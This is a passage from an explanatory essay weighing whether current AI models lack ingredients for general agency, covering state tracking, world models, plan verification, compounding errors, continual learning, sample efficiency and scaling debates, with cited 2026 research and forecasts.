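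Even if the assumption is true, the limit may matter only for very long lists of swaps. One can combine 1,000 swaps in pairs to get 500 rearrangements, combine those in pairs to get 250, and reach the final arrangement after ten rounds. A million swaps take twenty rounds. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives the matching lower bound, that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rearrangements. A transformer with dozens of layers may therefore be deep enough for lists far longer than most tasks involve, even if each round takes several layers.

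Current models fail much sooner than that. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked a model with 27 billion weights to combine two rearrangements of five items without visible reasoning. It answered 3 of 100 problems correctly, and usually copied the latest rearrangement as its answer. The theorem cannot explain this, because combining two rearrangements does not take unlimited depth. Lee likewise notes that a limit for arbitrarily long inputs does not establish why a model fails on short ones. The model had apparently never learned to combine them in a single pass.

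Training on the task itself does not remove the difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems by whether a program sets a variable once, overwrites it, adds to it or swaps it with another. Small transformers failed to master the swapping problems even at the lengths they had trained on. A recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet mastered them at those lengths, and one version of it also handled lists about ten times longer. Four leading commercial models did well when values were only set or overwritten, but fell to chance on adding and swapping once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The harder kinds of tracking also seem to occur in ordinary computer programs, not only in puzzles.

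Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as happens in a chain of thought. Lee's model got 96 of the 100 two-step problems right when it could write out its steps. Similarly, hardly anyone could follow 1,000 swaps in their head, but most people could with pencil and paper. General agency seems to require some way of doing many steps in order, but it need not be inside the network.

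The limit comes from the parallelism that made very large models affordable to train, so developers are reluctant to give it up. A transformer can train on all the tokens of a text at once because no token has to wait for the network to finish processing the one before it. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

### Predicting the consequences of actions

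Yann LeCun thinks that the main thing missing is a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun defined this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an action one imagines taking, and predicts the state that will result. In symbols,

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action and f is the world model.

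An agent that has f can plan by search. It imagines several series of actions, applies f repeatedly to predict where each would lead, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Usually it then carries out only the first action, observes what happened and plans again. A robot could discover in this way, before moving, that reaching straight for a glass would knock over the bottle in front of it.

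The search soon becomes too large to check every plan. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion plans of ten steps. People avoid this by planning at several levels. Someone travelling to another country decides to fly before deciding how to get to the airport, and never plans each footstep. LeCun's programme includes hierarchical planning of this kind, which needs a world model that can predict in broad terms as well as in detail.

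LeCun doesn't think developers can get such a model by extending the methods of language models to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but the number of possible next frames of a video is astronomically large, and most of the detail in them is unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. A network that has to predict every pixel either averages the many possible pictures, which blurs the leaves, or invents their movements. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun says that the whole idea of a generative model "does not work in the real world".

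LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns what the camera sees now into a list of numbers, and turns what it sees a moment later into another list. A second network, the predictor, tries to work out the later list from the earlier one. If x is the present view and y the later one, training makes this quantity small:

‖Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc(y)‖²

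The encoder doesn't have to reproduce the leaves, so it can leave them out and keep the position of an approaching car. A version for planning also gives the predictor the action. The designers have to add something to training to stop the encoder from turning every view into the same list, which would make prediction perfect but useless.

JEPA has had some success. LeCun says that AMI Labs' video models can detect physically impossible events, and Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. But planning by simulating consequences still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

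He was much harsher about language models. At Brown he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that in the physical world they are "completely helpless". At the RAISE Summit he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them useless for video and industrial sensor signals. He also argued that text provides too little information, since the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years.

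Comparing the bytes in visual data and text proves less than it seems to. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while text contains only what people chose to write down. Children born blind also learn to plan without any visual data, though they do have touch and hearing.

LeCun's case is strongest for physical work, and both of his examples of machines that are still missing, fully self-driving cars and domestic robots, are physical. It is weaker for work on a computer, where the state of the world is often text and the training data contain many commands followed by their results. A network that predicts such text well has to predict what the commands will do. It may not use those predictions when it chooses what to do next, and researchers disagree about how much of a world model training on text produces. But LeCun has to show more than that these networks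 lack a separate component called a world model.

### Proposing a plan and checking it

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has long worked on automated planning, argues that language models can propose plans but cannot verify them. A plan is correct if each action is possible at the point where it occurs and the goal has been achieved by the end. To verify a delivery plan, a checker goes through the actions in order. If the plan says to load the parcel at the depot, the checker confirms that the van is there, records that the parcel is now in the van, and moves on to the next action. A plan can read well and still fail at the first step because the van is in the garage.

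In Kambhampati's view, a language model produces something that resembles the plans in its training data. When it reviews its own plan, it produces something that resembles a review, so the review is no more trustworthy than the plan. Many researchers expected the review to go better because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Kambhampati replies that this helps only a system that works the answer out. Checking may be no easier for a system that recalls something similar. He adds that a model uses the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is, whereas a system that searches for a solution would be expected to use more on harder problems.

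He therefore recommends that a language model propose a plan and a separate program check it against the rules. If the program finds faults, it reports them and the model tries again. Any guarantee that the plan is correct comes from the program.

The point about computation holds for each token but not for a whole answer, because a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Checking a plan is the same kind of task as following swaps, so a model that can keep track of a state in writing can check a plan action by action, though it will sometimes make mistakes. "Cannot verify" is therefore too strong as a claim about every language model. Asking what share of its mistakes a model catches is more useful, because this share matters a great deal over a long task.

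### How errors build up over a long task

In lectures since 2023, LeCun has used a short calculation to argue that models which write one token at a time will always be unreliable over long answers. Let e be the probability that any one step takes the answer irretrievably off course. The probability of getting through n steps is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success is 37% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. If the formula described real agents, even a small error rate would rule out long tasks.

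The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Suppose instead that an agent never errs on nine tasks out of ten and errs on 10% of steps in the tenth, perhaps because it has misunderstood the instructions. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it now succeeds on about 90% of tasks, whether they take 100 steps or 1,000, because all its errors fall in the same tenth of tasks.

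The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If the agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 99% of those errors, only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps rises to about 90%. The following figures vary the share of errors that the agent repairs, keeping the error rate at 1% and the errors independent.

| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
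|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that repairs some of its errors still succeeds less often as tasks get longer, but each tenfold cut in its unrepaired errors lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. An agent with a 1% error rate per step must repair about 93% of its errors to finish half of its 1,000-step tasks.

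How realistic this is depends on the task. A programmer's agent can run the program, see that it crashes and restore the earlier version, but it can't take back a payment or an email so easily. Tracking swaps leaves especially little room for error, because one mistake makes the arrangements after it wrong. Lee added a small trained component to a language model to read each rearrangement in a long list, and had a separate program combine them exactly. In one test of 299 lists, each with 43,687 rearrangements, the only mistake was at number 278 of one list, and all 43,410 arrangements recorded from there to the end of that list were wrong.

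Lee also tried to catch such mistakes by having the system keep several possible arrangements whenever the reading was uncertain. In a replay of earlier runs, this handled all 24 errors in the set. But Lee later found another error where the system had been confident, which no check based on confidence will catch. Keeping several arrangements also left much unresolved. In long lists, the system could not narrow the possibilities to a single exact arrangement at 74% to 99.7% of the positions unless a later observation settled the matter.

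Errors also compound in LeCun's own proposal. A planner that predicts a hundred steps ahead feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, and if each prediction has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, only 37% of its hundred-step predictions will avoid a bad error. The planner limits this problem by taking one action, observing the result and planning again. A language-model agent that reads the output of each command before writing the next one gets the same kind of correction.

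## The case that a general agent must learn from its own experience

An agent that reads the output of each command can correct a mistake during a task, but its weights stay frozen. It may repeat the mistake in a later task unless the scaffold saves a note about it. Some critics think a system that has stopped learning cannot be a general agent. Others object that networks need far more experience than people do to learn many skills.

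### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning and won a Turing Award. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's AI company Keen to start his own, Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his cofounder Khurram Javed explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They object that models stop learning after release, not to how much training they get beforehand.

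Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They say this must be true because the world contains other agents. Two of the largest AI systems in existence could not fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is.

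A courier who can remember only 100 streets in a city of 10,000 will pick the main roads if she has to choose before she knows where she will work. If she can keep replacing the streets she remembers, she will soon know the side streets of her own district, and she will also cope when the city closes one.

Sutton and Javed think synthetic training data cannot solve the problem, because the program that generates it describes a much smaller world than the real one. Their interviewer objected that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers build the simulator, find out where it differs from real roads and correct it, so people are still the ones learning from experience. He wants agents to build and correct their own simulators.

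The hypothesis gives a good reason why an agent must keep taking in new information, but not why the information must go into its weights. The courier could carry a notebook, and a language-model agent could look up a road closure. Javed makes a better case for changing the weights with the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, and it is hard to see how a notebook could replace that practice.

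### Goals and feedback

Sutton also objects to how language models learn during training. When a network learns to predict text, the feedback on each guess shows only what a person wrote, not whether it was true or useful. If every cookbook gave the wrong baking time for a cake, a network that reproduced it would score perfectly, even if following the recipe burned the cake.

Imitation also doesn't supply a goal. A chess player who wants to win can learn from losing, but one who only wants to play the moves a grandmaster would play has no reason to care about the result.

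According to Sutton, no animal learns from examples of the correct output. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say the word. Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, a different sound would come out, so he has to discover the right movements by trying.

All this describes a network trained only on text better than a current agent. Reinforcement learning supplies a goal and feedback on whether the model reached it. Sutton can still object that people choose the tasks and write the tests for success, and that feedback no longer changes the weights after release.

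David Silver, Sutton's former doctoral student, wants to do without imitation altogether. His precedent is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It beat one of the strongest chess programs without having seen a human game. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued that human data also limit what a system can discover. A system trained on the writings of a thousand years ago would have explained physics as people did then, and would have needed experiments to find the errors. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company is now valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods that worked for games.

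AlphaZero had advantages that are rare outside games. It could calculate exactly what position each move would produce, and it could play millions of games because each soon ended in a clear result. Sutton acknowledges the difference and says he sees essentially no cases in which a system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it.

At least one program, EfficientZero, is a partial exception. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes how it learned to predict Atari games and practised on its own predictions. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a person who had also played for two hours. Javed makes a narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself. In Sutton's proposed design, OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), the agent would set its own subproblems, learn skills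 that solve them and plan using those skills. He said in July 2026 that nobody can build it yet and that general AI may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away, according to a Chinese news report by Hu (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

### The employee who improves

Patel argues from the example of ordinary jobs, where employers often say that new employees take six months or more to become worth their cost. In that time they learn how the organization fits together, how to work with their colleagues and which mistakes are common. Nobody could have taught them this beforehand, because the knowledge exists only in that workplace. Patel compares a language model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting classroom exercises but has never had an internship.

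An earlier essay, Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a network could easily learn this. Patel thought this missed the point and argued that human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up a separate training process for every small part of their job.

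Developers can reply that they release new models often and can train them on what happened to the old ones, so the series of versions learns even though each version is frozen. This works for lessons that apply to many users. The programming tool Cursor, for example, updates its autocomplete model this way from more than 400 million requests a day. But Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific, without competing with 100,000 other users over what it should learn.

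### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating each user's copy after every conversation is technically possible, but new learning tends to damage old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights is enough to show how. Suppose it predicts how many days a parcel will take:

days = w₁ + w₂ · f

Here f is 1 for a fragile parcel and 0 for any other. Training has set w₁ to 2 and w₂ to 1, so the network correctly predicts two days for ordinary parcels and three for fragile ones. Then the courier changes how it handles fragile parcels, and one takes five days. The prediction was two days short, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the usual training rule raises each weight by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The network now correctly predicts 3 + 2 = 5 days for fragile parcels, but it also predicts three days for ordinary ones, which still take two. The prediction for ordinary parcels got worse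 because both predictions use w₁. In a large network, a single weight can affect many predictions.

Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own learning rate, or step size, which the network also learns. If ordinary parcels have taken two days for years, the rate for w₁ should have become very small. With rates of 0.01 for w₁ and 0.99 for w₂, the same late parcel changes the weights to 2.02 and 2.98. The network again predicts five days for fragile parcels, and its prediction for ordinary ones has barely moved. The rates are a guess, based on the past, about which knowledge is likely to change. If the courier had slowed all its deliveries, the network would have changed the wrong weight.

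The other part is continual backpropagation, which deals with a related problem. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. A network starts with varied random weights, which give training many possible features to build on. Training gradually reduces this variety, and the network becomes worse at learning anything new. Continual backpropagation keeps adding units with new random weights, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

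Sutton and Javed expect the combination to work much better than present methods, but say developing it will take a couple of years. It could not be added to an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the start of training.

### Learning within the context window

A model also learns without changing its weights. Given three examples of an unfamiliar notation, it can often use the notation correctly for the rest of the conversation. Javed doesn't count this as learning. In his view, the context changes only the model's current state, and training has already fixed how the model responds to that state. But a user who wants the notation applied correctly doesn't need to settle what counts as learning. The practical questions are how much a model can learn this way and how long the learning lasts.

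What a model learns during a conversation usually lasts only until the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to the amnesia of patients who cannot form new memories. Dwarkesh Patel described how a model began to suggest good paragraphs after he rewrote a bad one, then lost what it had learned about his style when the session closed. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered this a failure to use the tools well. A scaffold can save samples of someone's style and load them in the next session.

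Patel answers that notes don't pass on skills. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong, and hands the instrument and the notes to another beginner, who does the same. Nobody in that line would ever play well. The comparison is fair for an ability the model lacks altogether, but less fair for most office work, where the model already has the general skill and needs specific details, such as that one client wants invoices in euros.

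The alternative is to keep everything in the context window. For an employee's first six months, that would mean a record of about 1,000 working hours. Patel estimates that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, so the words would fill about three million tokens. He estimates that an hour of video takes a million tokens, so a visual record would take a billion. One of his examples, a language model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, or about a terabyte for the words and 320 terabytes for the video. Newer designs compress this memory, so the words may soon be manageable. Patel also thinks storing everything is the wrong aim, because people understand their work better by keeping a few lessons and forgetting the rest.

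### Intelligence as efficient learning

A system could keep learning forever and still learn too slowly to be useful. The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines it as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. In simplified form,

intelligence ∝ average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

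GD, the generalization difficulty, measures how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. P is the relevant knowledge built into the system, and E is its experience of the task. On this definition, skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough data. If two chess programs play equally well, but one needed a thousand games to learn and the other a billion, the first is more intelligent.

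This definition implies something about what a system can do only when combined with the premise that general agents must handle situations in which experience is scarce. General agency does include handling unfamiliar situations, which supports this premise.

Learning to drive is the usual example. A writer for the publication Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the real miles alone amount to 8 million hours of driving, or 160,000 times as long as the writer's practice.

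That ratio exaggerates the difference. Participants in a discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* agree that a teenager also brings a lifetime of other experience to the first lesson. By sixteen, someone has spent about 90,000 waking hours learning to see, judge distances and guess what other people will do. Counting those hours reduces the ratio to about 90. The 200 million miles also include those Waymo's cars drove after they could already drive safely. Counting the simulated miles, however, would raise the ratio again.

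The gap is larger for language. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

### What evolution supplied

Evolution accounts for part of the difference. Newborns already prefer to look at face-like patterns. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. In Chollet's formula, people would then need little experience (E) because evolution gave them a lot of built-in knowledge (P).

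But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far less than a language model's training text. It cannot contain lessons about everything people do, and it certainly contains none about cars. Patel points out that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. Whatever evolution supplied must be compact and widely useful, perhaps a set of drives and a good way of learning. The reply from evolution therefore explains the human advantage but does not show that machines already have it.

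### Choosing what to learn from

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that active exploration is a large part of what children have and AI lacks. On the podcast Mindscape, she described children as explorers and adults as exploiters, who mostly use what they think they already know. A learner who explores can need less experience, because it can choose the most informative test. Suppose one of eight blocks makes a machine light up. A child will find it in three tests by trying four blocks together, then two of the four that could still be the right one, then one of the last two. If the child instead watches somebody try the blocks one at a time, it may take seven tests.

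Gopnik's group gave four-year-olds a task of this kind, in which machines on a screen lit up for some combinations of virtual blocks and not for others (Wladawsky-Berger 2023). The children were good at working out the rules, while the large AI models of that time struggled. Gopnik concluded that an intelligent computer should be able to learn about the world as a child does, as well as talk about it like an adult. She still holds that children have abilities AI lacks, and titled her July 2026 essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik 2026).

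In an interview with Jin (2026), *对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton similarly said that babies move on from a toy once they have nothing more to learn from it. He would build the same tendency into agents by rewarding them for their own progress in learning.

Machines can explore too, however. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik co-wrote, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft. For both people and agents, the variety of situations visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment, or influence over what happened next, kept growing. This resembles a search for novelty followed by a search for control. The result counts against the idea that only living things explore in this way, though it doesn't show that the agents learned as much as the children from each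 discovery.

### Learning slowly and still becoming capable

Inefficient learning matters less when a developer has to pay for it only once. A driving school has to teach every student from the beginning, but Waymo can copy what its system has learned into every car. Charlie O'Neill's *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* argues that the sample efficiency comparison with humans measures the wrong kind of learning. It measures training, which is enormously wasteful, rather than how quickly the finished model picks up a new task.

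The waste does matter when a task can't be repeated many times. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming problem at once, but they can't all run the same election campaign, and it takes months to find out whether a campaign decision was right. Patel expects slower progress in such fields, including law and building a business, unless what models learn from checkable tasks carries over.

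Even so, Patel now expects superintelligence much sooner than he did. Early in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away, but in November he predicted it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He has not withdrawn his complaint about learning, and says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). He changed his forecast because AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so models can become very good at it even if they need a great deal of repetition to learn. They might then find the more efficient way of learning that they lack.

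## The case that nothing essential is missing

If AI models doing AI research find a better way of learning, as Patel thinks they might, ordinary engineering will have supplied one of the ingredients that critics say are missing. Many researchers think that machines already have everything essential, or will get the rest through ordinary engineering too. They argue from the history of AI, from evolution and from the speed of recent progress.

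### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, many researchers wanted programs to use the concepts of strong players, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from recordings beat programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and shapes by hand until neural networks learned better ones from examples.

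Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps a program at once, but people have to keep adding to it. A program that searches or learns can improve whenever it runs on a faster computer. The lesson was bitter because researchers had hoped to succeed by putting their own understanding of thought into machines.

This history is a reason to doubt that engineers must build in symbols or a separate planner. It is weaker evidence that today's language models are enough. General methods also have structure that people had to invent, such as the transformer architecture, and Sutton himself has criticized language models.

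### Evolution as a blind search

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or foresight. Mutations change organisms at random, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. If this blind search could find everything that general agency needs, then a search that people direct should be able to find it too.

Training a network is a more directed search than evolution. Evolution makes a few random changes at a time and tends to keep those that help, whereas the training algorithm calculates which way to adjust each of the network's parameters to reduce the error, and does so for all of them at once.

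But evolution took more than three billion years and tested an enormous number of organisms, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to match that. The evolution of intelligence may also have been a fluke. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it arose on their planet, even if that happens on one planet in a trillion.

Octopuses and crows are some evidence that intelligence did not evolve by a fluke. Both solve problems well, and they probably evolved this ability separately, since their last common ancestor was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. But neither has general agency of the human kind, so the step from problem-solving to that kind of agency may still have been rare. Evolution also worked on living bodies in a physical world, which some critics say machines lack. Evolution therefore shows that the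 ingredients of intelligence can arise without a designer, but not that training on text will produce them.

### Progress without a visible barrier

The best-known measure of AI agents' progress is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year.

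The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every estimate of human time were twice the true value, every horizon would be too, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

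If models lacked something that long tasks require, progress should slow once tasks are long enough for the lack to matter. It has not slowed so far. But most of these tasks have results that a computer can check, and a model might lack something that matters mainly in other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of progress and found no acceleration in one, an index based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work. A missing ingredient could therefore show up as slow progress on some kinds of task while the main trend continues.

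### Scale alone, or scale and research

The view that nothing essential is missing has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that larger versions of today's models, trained in the same way on more data, will reach general agency. The weak form is that ordinary research will supply whatever is needed, including new designs and training methods.

Someone who holds the weak form can agree with much of what the critics say. They can accept, for example, that general agency requires continual learning and that current models lack it, but think the lack is temporary. LeCun's statement that "just" scaling language models won't produce human-level AI contradicts the strong form but not the weak one.

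Prominent researchers now mostly defend a position between the two. According to Transformer, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach general AI "with some innovation", and sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has returned to "the age of research again, just with big computers".

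A single clear failure could refute the strong form. If a developer trained a model with a hundred times more computation and it was no better at some necessary skill, scale alone would not be enough for that skill. The same result would be little evidence against the weak form, because a defender could say that researchers will find another method, and would count that as a success.

This makes the weak form easy to defend, but even if true, it is of little use to a forecaster without a date. For example, physicists know of no law that forbids fusion power, but more than seventy years of ordinary research had not produced a commercial fusion power station by 2025.

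A proof that no computer could do something that general agents must do would refute the weak form. It would count against the weak form if developers spent heavily on one ability for years and it barely improved while others did. Continual learning is a good test, because several companies are working on it and users would soon notice if one succeeded. It would also count against the weak form if progress stopped as soon as developers could no longer increase computation, since that would suggest that research had contributed little of its own.

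### Where recent progress came from

Developers measure training computation by the number of arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress means finding a better method that gets the same result from fewer operations, or a better result from the same number. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

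Other evidence comes from pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training. A network's loss on unseen text is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a network has read "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of one half, its loss on that word is 0.69, compared with 1.39 for a probability of one quarter.

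In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The speed-up depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

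Steady growth in computation should have made progress slow down. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss that training can still remove by a fixed percentage. At 10%, a removable loss of 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each step gains less than the one before. A sevenfold acceleration therefore suggests better methods, a sudden jump in computation, or both.

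The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research along with computing power it had not been able to use. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss would then be partly catching up, and less likely to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

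The strong form fits the years before the acceleration less well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, yet OpenAI's loss hardly differed between them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning to reason. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

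A defender of the strong form can answer that reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of computation, so these gains came from scale as well. This is partly true, but researchers first had to work out how to train models this way, and under the strong form no new methods should have been needed. OpenAI's chief scientist offers a better defence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that the other techniques mostly harness intelligence gained by training a network to predict a very large amount of data. If so, pretraining may be the most important part of the process, but the other techniques are still needed to make it useful.

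Scale and research are also hard to separate, because some inventions help only in large models. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it measured, projected to a large training run, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The other was replacing the LSTM, an older recurrent design, with the transformer. The switch to the transformer, one of the most valuable changes measured, removed recurrence, which some critics consider essential.

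Much of the other research has been unglamorous work, such as improving training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the methods and data published in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that progress could stall if developers run out of good text and cannot replace it with synthetic text.

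This evidence favours the weak form over the strong form. Capabilities grew a great deal in ways that neither loss nor model size explained, and researchers kept finding improvements, many as ordinary as filtering web pages. But the evidence comes from problems that researchers did solve, so it gives less reason to expect a solution to a different kind of problem, such as learning for years without forgetting.

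### Whether minds are too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith reject the weak form as well as the strong one. In the 2023 edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argued that no research could produce general AI, because the mind is a complex system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply by a computer scientist and philosopher, sets out their argument in steps, which come down to these:

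1. Engineers can create human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The human neurocognitive system is complex, and nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict it.

Therefore engineers cannot create human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith give two main reasons why complex systems are hard to predict. First, averages leave out essential information about these systems. For example, the average of a thousand people's incomes this year is little help in predicting one person's income over the next thirty. Second, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. What someone says in a quarrel may depend on a remark from ten years earlier.

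Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". Rapaport objects that this shows at most that known kinds of mathematics are not enough, and that to prove impossibility they would have to rule out unknown kinds too. He also distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works inside, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. He argues that AI needs only simulation, and that a machine's abilities need only fall within the wide human range, rather than match those of a particular person.

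The way people build language models supports Rapaport on emulation. Developers set up a training process and then test what comes out, without equations that predict a brain or even what the finished network will write. Evolution likewise produced brains without a mathematical model of them. Making something doesn't require being able to predict it, so the argument fails at its first step unless Landgrebe and Smith can show that emulation is the only way to build general AI.

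Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a machine would still have to act in a complex world that it cannot predict exactly. Rapaport answers that people have to do this too, and manage with imperfect predictions. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. Rapaport would compare the number of serious accidents instead. A self-driving car might cause some kinds of accident that people never do and still be safer overall.

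## Missing-ingredient arguments in the history of biology

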